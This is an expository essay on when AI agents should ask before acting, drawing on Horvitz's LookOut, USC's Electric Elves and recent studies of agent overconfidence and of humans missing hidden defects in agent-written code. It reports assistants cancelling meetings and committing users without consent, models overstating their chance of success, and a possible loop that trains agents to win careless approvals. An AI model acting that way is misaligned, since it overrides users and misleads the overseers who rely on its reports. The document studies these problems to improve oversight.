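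The agent can also ask, which has an expected utility of 0.7 + 0.1p. To maximize expected utility, the agent should leave the gift-card code alone when p is below 0.20, ask when p is between 0.20 and about 0.78, and make the repair when p is higher.

Now suppose the extra job is to email an apology to every affected customer. Nobody can recall the emails, so an unwanted action has a utility of −9 instead of 0. If the other utilities stay the same, the agent should still start asking at 0.20, but act without asking only above about 0.98.

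### The cost of interrupting someone

The utilities change with what the user is doing. Horvitz pointed out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on other work, which raises the threshold for acting. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, which lowers the threshold.

A question also costs more when she is busy. This can enter the rule as a cost subtracted from both utilities for asking.

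| Cost of the interruption | Ask above | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | Never | 0.57 |

As the penalty for interrupting rises, the agent asks less often and acts on weaker evidence, so a busy programmer would find more changes she hadn't approved. Those changes may also do more harm while she is concentrating, and an agent that ignores this will act too readily. For the apology emails, a penalty of 0.2 hardly matters, since the agent should still ask at any probability between 0.60 and 0.96.

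### LookOut

Horvitz tried out these ideas in LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft Outlook, the mail and calendar software. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she would want to look at her calendar or arrange a meeting. It then did nothing, asked her or went ahead. If it went ahead, it searched the message for a date and time and drafted an appointment. It interpreted "tomorrow" in a message sent yesterday as today.

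LookOut also illustrates most of the twelve principles that Horvitz proposed for mixed-initiative software.

| Principle | What LookOut did |
|---|---|
| Offer automation that clearly improves on doing the job by hand | Replaced several steps of opening the calendar and filling in a form |
| Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals | Estimated how likely she was to want help |
| Consider her attention when timing help | Waited longer after she opened a long message |
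| Weigh costs and benefits before acting | Compared its estimate with two thresholds |
| Ask in order to settle important doubts | Asked when its estimate fell between the thresholds |
| Let her start and stop the help directly | Had an icon she could click, and left when she declined |
| Keep wrong guesses cheap | Withdrew if she didn't answer |
| Do less when less certain | Showed a whole week if it couldn't identify the day |
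| Let her refine the result | Left the draft appointment for her to correct and save |
| Behave politely | Made an apologetic gesture, through an animated character, before disappearing |
| Remember recent interactions | No example |
| Keep learning | Recorded which messages led her to use the calendar |

LookOut's estimate came from a text classifier, a program that learns from examples how to sort messages. Horvitz trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. This balance matters because the rule depends on the true probability that a message is relevant. If only one in ten messages in someone's inbox concerns a meeting, an estimate of 0.80 from this classifier corresponds to a true probability of about 0.31. With the thresholds of 0.20 and 0.78, LookOut would act when it should ask. Learning from the user's own mail could correct this over time.

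To decide when LookOut should offer help, Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before they opened the calendar. The time rose with the length of the message and then levelled off, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. Microsoft's web page for *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes related prototypes that used machine learning to estimate a person's mental load and focus of attention.

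A user could leave LookOut in manual mode and have it display a red tick whenever it would otherwise have stepped in. She could then compare its judgement with her own before letting it act. Horvitz demonstrated the method with LookOut but did not report how often it guessed correctly or whether it saved anyone time.

### When nobody answers

LookOut could safely withdraw when the user ignored it, because she could open the calendar herself. A user's silence causes more trouble when other people are waiting for the decision, as they were with Electric Elves, a set of software assistants that a research group at the University of Southern California used from June to December 2000. Each person had an assistant called Friday, which could postpone meetings, offer its user as a speaker and order lunch. Tambe, Bowring and colleagues wrote in their retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), that they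 had set out to study how the assistants coordinated and had not expected to have to study when each one should decide for itself.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes an early version of Friday that learned from its user's past choices which decisions to make and which to leave to her. When it left a decision to her, it waited indefinitely for her reply, so her colleagues could be sitting in the meeting room not knowing whether she was coming. The researchers then added a time-out, so that Friday decided if she did not reply within five minutes.

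The time-out caused new errors. One assistant cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because the time-out had forced it to choose. Another, which had generalised from too few examples, volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. Two further errors had little to do with the time-out. Tambe's assistant cancelled a meeting with the division's director, again because it had over-generalised, and another assistant postponed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

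A single time-out suited some situations much better than others. Users took about five minutes on average to reply at their desks, an hour on a handheld device and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. Scerri and colleagues assumed that the chance of a reply in the next minute stays the same however long the user has been silent. On that assumption, the chance of a reply within a five-minute time-out is 63% for a user at a desk but only 8% for one with a handheld device. For the presentation, it is about 0.2%, so the assistant would almost always decide alone. The assistant would also have no more information after the five minutes of silence than before.

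Scerri and colleagues replaced the single handover with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of steps that ends when somebody decides. They wrote the old time-out as H(5)A, meaning the human has control for five minutes, then the agent takes it. A strategy can also include D, a change to the plan that allows more time, such as delaying the meeting by fifteen minutes. In HDA, Friday asks, postpones the meeting if it gets no answer, and then decides.

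To value a strategy, they considered every moment at which a decision might come:

value of a strategy = sum over all moments of (chance that the decision comes then) × (quality of the decision − cost of waiting until then).

They also subtracted a penalty for any change of plan. The agent should therefore take control back once the expected loss from further waiting exceeds the advantage of having the user decide. Postponing the meeting helps most when she has a moderate chance of replying. She hardly needs the extra time if she is very likely to answer soon, and the delay is wasted if she is very unlikely to.

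The table gives some of their calculated values in arbitrary units, assuming each handover happens at its best possible time instead of always after five minutes.

| Meeting, and where the user is | Agent decides at once | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then agent decides | Ask, postpone, then agent decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, in her office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small, away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
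| Large, in her office | 14.6 | −7 trillion | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, away from the department | 14.6 | Lower still | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous negative values come from the assumption that the penalty for waiting grows exponentially, so only their sign and order mean much. In the other columns, asking first nearly triples the value for a small meeting when the user is in her office, but adds nothing for a large one when she is away.

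After the researchers built this reasoning into Friday, it monitored nearly 700 meetings and never repeated its four serious errors. For most users, the assistants made at least half of the postponements themselves. The evidence is limited because the designers were among the ten users and did not run the old and new versions side by side. Some people also started arriving a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late.

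A permission prompt that waits until someone answers is the strategy H with no time limit. Scerri and colleagues' model supports this strategy when the harm from waiting grows at a steady rate and the chance of a reply stays constant, because an hour of silence is then no new reason for the agent to take over. These conditions roughly hold for a coding agent that has stopped halfway through a new feature, although a long silence may mean that the programmer has gone home. When a payment server is failing, the losses may accelerate, so the agent can't rely on the first condition. If its instructions allow, it could switch to a backup server while it waits for a decision, much as an agent might postpone a meeting.

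### Can a language model supply the probability?

LookOut only had to estimate whether the user wanted help, since opening a calendar rarely fails. A coding agent also has to estimate whether its repair will work. Asking "Do you want me to fix the gift cards too?" settles whether the programmer wants the repair, but not whether it will work. If the agent doubts that it will, it could run a test or leave the repair to the programmer.

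Most of the evidence concerns the second doubt, where agents are too confident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had three models attempt 100 coding tasks, then review the finished repairs and estimate the chance that each was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
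| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The models gave similar estimates for successful and failed repairs, so subtracting the average error would not be enough to correct them. Given one successful and one failed repair, GPT-5.2-Codex would rate the successful one higher 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the other two models did worse. After this correction, GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates would cluster around 35%. They would be accurate on average, but an agent using them would make the same choice on almost every task.

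Watching the work in progress helped reviewers little, because their confidence fell during successful runs almost as much as during failed ones. Telling them to look for bugs worked better, cutting the share of failed repairs that received a confident estimate from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs alike.

More recent models may be better at judging their own chance of success. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked models to estimate that chance before they began command-line tasks. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models anyone can download, overestimated its success by 13 to 15 percentage points, while Qwen3.5-9B, which is small enough to run on a consumer device, overestimated by 38 to 41. On one task, both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A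 confidence threshold that suits one model can therefore be useless for another.

Training may improve an agent's estimates of whether it will succeed. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), researchers rewarded an agent for stating confidence that matched its results. The agent got better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. This could help it decide whether to accept a job, but would help less in deciding whether to trust a repair it has just made. Most of the evidence came from a small model in text-based games.

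### Do agents notice that something is missing?

An agent has to notice that information is missing before it can ask for it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested an extreme case by replacing the task description with a row of x's and giving models the option of asking a question. GPT-5.6 Sol still took an ordinary action in 81.3% of responses in a simulated household, 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory and 94.6% in an online shop. Some situations contained cues about how to continue, so acting could be reasonable. But models sometimes stated that the task was missing and carried on anyway.

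Missing information can be harder to notice when an instruction refers to it vaguely than when it leaves it out. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from tasks that agents could normally complete. A vague phrase such as "the file" often led agents to assume the wrong thing confidently, whereas deleting the detail altogether could make the gap more obvious. "Sort out the checkout" is vague in the same way.

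Telling an agent to ask more is a crude remedy. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The number of questions is also a poor measure of judgement, since an agent that always asks will never miss an unclear request. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore reports both that its trained agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of unclear instructions and that it decided correctly whether to ask in 83.95% of cases across unclear and complete instructions. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed considerably in how often they made the right decision.

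An agent can also state an assumption and proceed, an option that the rule leaves out. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) distinguishes agents that do this from those that ask and those that show no sign of noticing the gap. Stating an assumption takes less of the user's attention than asking a question, and she can correct it if she reads it in time.

### What a question is worth

Pu and colleagues measured how much asking questions helped agents. They built 285 incomplete versions of tasks and gave agents a tool for questioning a simulated user that had the missing details. A task counted as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

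| Tasks | Model | Runs with a question | Success without the user | Success with the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |
| Repairing code | GPT-5.2 | 81% | 69% | 91% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 79% | 79% |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 73% | 72% |

On the tool tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained as much as GPT-5.2 while asking about half as many questions. On the code repairs, Claude hardly asked any questions and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked many and overtook it. Neither always asking nor rarely asking was best for both kinds of task.

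Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user's availability. When its instructions described her as sitting beside it and waiting to help, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 percentage points. When they described her as very busy, it asked 124 questions and its progress rose by 16.7 points. The 142 extra questions therefore added only 8.9 points, about half as much per question as the other 124. This pattern would be expected if an agent asks its most useful questions first.

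The choice of questions matters too. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), researchers trained a model to clarify software tasks by asking relevant questions that a user could answer. An agent using its questions solved as many tasks as one using GPT-5's, with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld a detail from an agent and supplied it at a fixed point in the run, whether or not the agent had asked. They used 84 tasks and over 6,000 runs. These are the success rates on the tool tasks, again counting the best of three attempts.

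| Missing detail | Never supplied | After 10% of the run | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal, such as what to produce | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| The input, such as which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

Learning the goal after 10% of the run helped an agent almost as much as knowing it from the start, but by 30% about three-quarters of that benefit was gone. A late answer about the input could be worse than none. Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the midpoint does more harm than good, but their own code repair results contradict this, since learning a missing rule or limit 90% of the way through still raised success from 56% to 68%. Some task groups were also small.

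When the agents could choose whether to ask, they asked late or not at all. In 100 runs each on simulated office work, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and their first questions came on average 43% and 50% of the way through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. In Pu and colleagues' study, which used tasks from the same simulated company, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. Task selection may explain part of this gap, but the software around a model, called its harness, also matters. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports that the same change of harness could improve one model's success on incomplete tasks and reduce another's. A supervisor therefore can't assume that a model will ask as often in her tool as it did in a published test.

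### The quantities still missing

The chance of a reply is probably the easiest number in these calculations to estimate, because an agent can record how quickly its supervisor usually answers. The probability that she wants an action is harder to estimate. The experiments on missing details measure whether agents ask, but not whether an agent that is 80% sure of her wishes is right 80% of the time.

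Researchers have largely not measured how much interruptions by these agents disrupt users. The simulated users lose no time and forget nothing when an agent interrupts them, and Pu and colleagues leave measuring this disruption to later work. Their simulated user also knows every missing detail. The head of the research group had not thought to mention her students, so she might have given an unhelpful answer if her agent had asked a general question about her priorities. The utilities for asking should therefore be lower when the user may not know the answer, but nobody has established by how much.

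The harm of an unwanted action is the most problematic value. If the unwanted apology emails have a utility of −99 instead of −9, the threshold for sending them without asking rises from 0.98 to 0.998. The programmer would have to know the harm to within a factor of ten, and the agent would have to distinguish a 2% chance of being wrong from a 0.2% chance. There is little reason to expect such precision from models that misjudge their own success by 13 points or more. It is safer to require the agent to ask before actions like this, whatever its estimate. Users of Electric Elves could already do this by forbidding Friday to act alone in situations they chose.

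## Why do supervisors miss failures?

Making an agent ask before a risky action protects the supervisor only if she can recognise a bad proposal. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, doubted that people who mostly watch a machine could do this reliably. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that automating most of a job can make the rest harder. She wrote about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and reported little data of her own, but later researchers tested parts of her argument.

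### Bainbridge's argument

The argument has five premises.

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the operator with the others. She has to monitor the machine and take over when it can't cope.
2. Taking over needs more skill than normal operation, because something has usually gone wrong.
3. Skill and knowledge fade without practice, and monitoring gives her little practice.
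4. Someone who isn't controlling a process knows less about its current state.
5. People can't watch attentively for rare events for long.

If all five hold, the operator faces the hardest part of the job with less skill, information and attention than if she had been doing the whole job herself.

Bainbridge supported the third premise with studies of plant operators changing a process from one level to another. Experienced operators made a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overshot the target and then overcorrected. An expert who has spent months only monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. She may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from her own correction. Knowledge also fades without use. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire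 those skills.

In "Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from automation has no such preparation.

Studies of vigilance suggested that even highly motivated people can watch a source of information for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An alarm can watch it instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve this either, since people can copy down numbers without taking in what they mean.

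Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking a person to check a computer that was installed because it makes better decisions. The operator can't repeat its calculations quickly enough to check them, so she can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. A programmer is in a better position because she can read finished code at her own pace. She loses much of that advantage when agents produce more code than she has time to read.

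The argument is weaker where stopping the machine is safe and causes little disruption. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown in such cases, and a programmer can usually stop a coding agent without much harm. But the programmer first has to know that something is wrong. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She warned that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control.

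### Testing the argument

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested the premise about attention in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, using a flight simulation on a personal computer. In four 30-minute sessions, 40 people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. The participants also had to catch any malfunction that the system missed. For some of them, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

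After about 20 minutes, participants whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught nearly all the malfunctions, whether reliability was constant or changing. The difficulty therefore came at least partly from dividing attention between tasks, and predictable automation seems to have made monitoring easier to neglect. Developers who plan their next job while an agent works divide their attention in a similar way.

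In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both beginners and experts, and concluded that simple practice does not cure it. They also described automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking. This bias leads people to overlook problems that the machine misses and to act on its wrong recommendations, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

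The out-of-the-loop problem concerns what happens after automation fails. In *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people do a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. The amount of control people had kept while the system worked affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was a change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

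A 2014 meta-analysis combined this experiment with 17 others that compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions from least to most automated and calculated how closely that order matched the order of the results. A rank correlation of 1 means the measure always rose with automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent relation.

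| Measure | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance on the main task while the automation worked | 0.51 |
| Performance on the main task after it failed | −0.34 |
| Performance on other tasks while it worked | 0.29 |
| Workload | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to help people while it worked and hurt them when it failed. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the correlation was −0.84 for both performance after the failure and situation awareness. People seemed most likely to do worse when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action, and a coding agent is well past that point. But these averages measure how consistently people did worse but not by how much, so a one-second delay and a crash could count equally if they produced the same ranking.

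In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning objected that most of the experiments used students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 had other participants, and most of the correlations in those four were zero. They also reported first results from their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale control-room simulator with four levels of automated procedures. More automation had no consistent effect on the operators' routine performance or workload, but it had a large positive effect on their situation awareness.

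Bainbridge had already described a simulator study that could help explain this. Pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when outside conditions were abnormal but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, possibly because the autopilot freed them to think. Automating procedures may likewise give an experienced crew more time to follow what the plant is doing.

The nuclear results are good evidence that automation doesn't always reduce situation awareness, but much weaker evidence against the predicted loss after a failure. For their own experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning list no result for taking over after a failure. Of the four earlier experiments, only the one with air traffic controllers has such a result, and it showed no effect.

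Wickens (2017), who had worked on the meta-analysis, defended the claim that automation improves routine performance but worsens performance when it fails. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, he argued that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could answer some of Kaber's doubts about its use in design. His argument doesn't settle how well the model predicts the behaviour of professionals in realistic work. Programmers who know their code and choose their own tools may resemble the nuclear crew more than the students, so a study of people checking an agent's code is more useful here than another meta-analysis of older experiments.

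### An agent with hidden faults

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues ran such a study with 36 participants, most of whom rated their Python skills as intermediate (*Looks Fine to Me*, 2026). One of the researchers was Pattie Maes, whose interface agents in the 1990s learned from their users.

Each participant used a coding agent to write six short functions, in two rounds of three. In each round, one of the agent's first versions was correct, one had a silent defect and one failed visibly. The automatic check that participants had to run before handing in their work missed the silent defect but caught the visible failure, which came with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers told them at the start that the check covered only basic functions and that passing it did not guarantee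 correct code.

Two participants had no usable result for their last task, which left 71 tasks with silent defects. Participants repaired 28 of these, or 39%.

| Task | Silent defect | Repaired | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| List who attended each class | Left members out of any further classes they attended | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
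| Find each machine's current status | Kept the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Order a waiting list | Kept a member's first listed request instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different when sorting | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Total each member's bill | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The programmers were almost as confident about the classes, where one in twelve succeeded, as about the waiting list, where nearly half did. Of the 43 defects that remained in the code, 34 had a confidence rating of 4 or 5, so a manager would have learned very little by asking the programmers whether they were sure.

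### Where the checking failed

Dissanayake and colleagues traced each silent defect through the steps needed to repair it. In the billing task, the function ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or sensibly testing cancelled charges would not necessarily reveal this. But if the programmer entered a charge and an equal refund, the total was not zero, as it should have been. She then had to recognise that the result was wrong and correct the code.

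| Step reached | Both rounds (71 tasks) | First round (36) | Second round (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did more than run the required check | 65 | 33 (92%) | 32 (91%) |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 (50%) | 22 (63%) |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 15 (42%) | 20 (57%) |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 11 (31%) | 19 (54%) |
| Repaired it | 26 | 9 (25%) | 17 (49%) |

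Two more repairs, one in each round, bring the total to 28. These used other methods, and at least one involved reading and editing the code directly.

In six of the 43 failures, participants relied on the required check alone. In another 23, they checked further, but only in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five, they tested for the wrong problem, in five they misread a result that revealed the defect, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

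The programmers repaired the defect in 26 of the 35 cases where they had evidence of it. Most failures came earlier, when they chose what to check. Nearly all of them made some extra effort, but they often ran tests that could not have revealed the problem, so complacency, in the sense of checking too seldom, doesn't describe them well. One participant who succeeded had noticed that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, so they tested that requirement separately.

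The programmers repaired 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, although they did not check more often. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the programmers targeted their checks better and interpreted the results better. Better interpretation has stronger support, because the increases in recognising and repairing defects were statistically significant, while the increases in testing relevant risks and producing evidence were not. The programmers recognised 11 of the 15 defects that their tests exposed in the first round and 19 of 20 in the second.

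Between the rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. One participant had been sure of all three. After learning that one had failed, they suspected a trap and checked more carefully from then on. This feedback probably helped, but every participant received it, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Ordinary users also rarely get such feedback.

The effect of a visible failure is less clear. Participants repaired about 39% of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. Timing seemed to matter: they repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was a correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure made people more careful for a short time.

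This result is fragile because only six participants did the tasks in the order with a correct task in between. If their extra care had simply worn off, their repair rate should have been about 39%, the rate before any failure, but it was 9%. A difference between the groups or chance seems at least as likely an explanation, although the result held up when the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

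Other possible warning signs of a missed defect also have limitations. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it, but repairing a defect takes time. They typed for a smaller share of the time when they caught the defect, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably separate success from failure. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked a little better than asking how confident they were. Among the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other, thoroughness ratings averaged 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. A rating is useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because some people rate themselves highly on everything.

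The rate of missed defects could be higher or lower in real work. A third of the tasks had silent defects, which probably made the participants more suspicious than they would be with a usually reliable agent. But some said they made less effort because nothing important depended on the code. The tasks were also unfamiliar and took only a few minutes each, while programmers on real projects know the code better but have much more of it to check.

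### Losing attention and losing skill

A programmer may miss a fault because they are distracted or because they have forgotten how to do the job, and each problem needs different help. Pointing at the suspicious line may be enough for a distracted programmer, but one who has forgotten how to do the job may look straight at it and still not see what is wrong.

*Looks Fine to Me* suggests that programming skill matters a great deal. Beginners repaired 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the beginner and advanced groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that less experienced programmers were not correspondingly less confident. An agent can therefore help someone produce code that she can't check but still feels confident about.

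These figures compare people with different amounts of skill, so they don't show that anyone lost skill. One of 12 regular AI users told Dissanayake and colleagues in preliminary interviews that "my coding skills are getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. Her report is plausible, but she may have been judging her memory of details she no longer needs. To measure any loss of skill, researchers would have to test people without the machine before and after a period of using it.

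In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the broad claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", which covers loss of both attention and skill. As evidence of lost skill, they cite Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues' 2025 study of endoscopists at several medical centres who had been exposed to AI during colonoscopies. This is closer to the needed test than an interview, because it concerns professionals and a skill they had before the AI arrived. But the study was observational, so other changes in the doctors' work or patients could have contributed to any decline. Looking for abnormalities in live video also differs from reviewing code, which doesn't change while the reviewer reads it.

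Mitchell and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, which found weaker connectivity between brain areas in people who used a language model to write essays. The weaker connectivity may reflect less effort while writing, and it doesn't establish that those people would be worse at writing or checking an essay without help.

Beginners who always delegate may never acquire the skills that experts can lose through disuse. Bainbridge raised this concern about the second generation of plant operators, and Mitchell and colleagues make the same argument about people who learn a trade with agents. In a company, this problem may take longer to appear than skill loss among experts, because experienced staff can keep catching faults until they leave.

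### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues' claim depends on several assumptions, and the evidence for some is stronger than for others. There is direct evidence that people often check an agent's work poorly. Developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described their shortcuts, and Dissanayake and colleagues measured the defects that people missed in an experiment. Passi worked on both the interviews and the position paper, so the experiment is more independent support.

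Attention may also decline the longer people use agents, but this is less certain. In the flight-simulation experiment, detection was worse after only 20 minutes, and one of Dissanayake's interviewees said they stopped checking once the system was "doing a good job". Yet participants who often delegated work to agents did no worse at finding silent defects than those who rarely delegated. This comparison can't rule out a decline, because frequent users may have started with more skill. People may also become less careful about approvals during a run as they give more of them, which is a separate question from how well they review finished work.

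The claim that using agents makes programmers lose the skills needed to supervise them rests mainly on analogy with doctors, essay writers and plant operators, who do different work. Advanced programmers caught more defects than less advanced ones, so it is reasonable to expect that losing programming skill would make someone a worse supervisor. But that comparison doesn't show that using agents causes the loss.

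The slogan also leaves the cause unclear. Bainbridge argues that people lose skill because they no longer do the work, and overseeing the machine gives them too little practice to make up for it. But a programmer who reviews an agent's code all day is practising review, so after a year she may write worse code and be better at finding the kinds of mistakes agents make. The improvement in the second round, though brief and possibly caused by the feedback, fits this shift in skill better than a steady decline. Testing the same programmers on hidden defects several months apart, with and without regular agent use, would distinguish the two.

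Mitchell and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which tired supervisors approve plans that sound fluent and confident, developers treat the approvals as signs of success, and training on those signals produces agents whose work is even easier to approve without thinking. They cite research in which people preferred AI systems that agreed with them too readily. This research makes the loop plausible, but they present it only as a potential risk and did not demonstrate it with agents.

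They answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for a person to judge, they argue, while an agent takes actions that the person is supposed to authorise, and agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. These are reasons to expect adaptation to be harder, but they don't show that it will fail. The second round suggests that people may adapt quite quickly if someone shows them what they missed.

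### Which remedies have been tested?

Mitchell and colleagues list remedies mostly from other fields and did not test them on people supervising agents. One is to make a person record her own view before seeing the machine's recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that such measures, which they call cognitive forcing functions, can reduce overreliance on AI advice, though Mitchell and colleagues note that users may like these systems less. Before reading a coding agent's code, a programmer could write down three cases that might go wrong. This addresses the point where most of the checks in *Looks Fine to Me* failed, but it would become useless if she wrote the same three cases every time.

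Employers could also plant known errors to see whether supervisors catch them. Airports similarly measure screeners' performance by inserting images of dangerous objects into X-ray scans of luggage. The first round of *Looks Fine to Me* was close to an unplanned trial of this idea, since participants encountered planted defects, learned their results and then caught more defects. A proper test would need a comparison group that wasn't told its results.

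Bainbridge advised against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would then stop trusting the computer. Telling people afterwards which errors were planted should reduce this loss of trust, but it would not help if someone forgot to remove a planted error before releasing the software.

Mitchell and colleagues also propose measuring review times, disagreements with the agent and requests for more information. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change their behaviour to satisfy the measure. For example, a programmer whose review time is measured can leave the code open without reading it. The weak results for eye movements and heart rate are another reason not to expect a working automatic attention detector soon.

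Participants missed most silent defects in tasks that took less than ten minutes, so breaks and rotation, though sensible for people who monitor for hours, are unlikely to be enough. Warnings are unlikely to be enough either, because participants knew that the required check did not guarantee correct code, and many still did nothing else that could have exposed the defect.

Regular practice without the machine is the most direct remedy for lost skill. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or using a simulator if that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she wanted simulator training to cover general problem-solving strategies. She also thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would have so few chances to intervene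 in ordinary work. A company that adopts agents to save programmers' time would have to set aside some of that time for practice.

*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea to the usual remedies, including training, procedures and better design. It uses "irony" to mean a solution that makes a problem worse. An extra review step could do this if the programmer checks less carefully because she expects the next reviewer to find what she missed.

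Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the interface show what a passed check has established and which requirements remain untested. In the billing task, a note that no test included a refund would have shown the programmer where to look. They have not yet tested this proposal, and an agent that misunderstood refunds when it wrote the code might also leave them off the list of untested requirements.

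## Does approving each action keep a person in control?

A programmer who reviews finished code can take her time and run it. A permission prompt usually shows her only a single command and interrupts other work. If she allows a command that deletes the wrong files, a careful review afterwards won't bring them back. Even when an agent needs her approval for every action, her control depends on whether she refuses the right requests, and research on alarms helps explain why this is hard.

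### Why most warnings are false

An alarm can miss a real danger or sound when nothing is wrong. If dangers are rare, most alerts from even an accurate alarm will be false, because safe events far outnumber dangerous ones.

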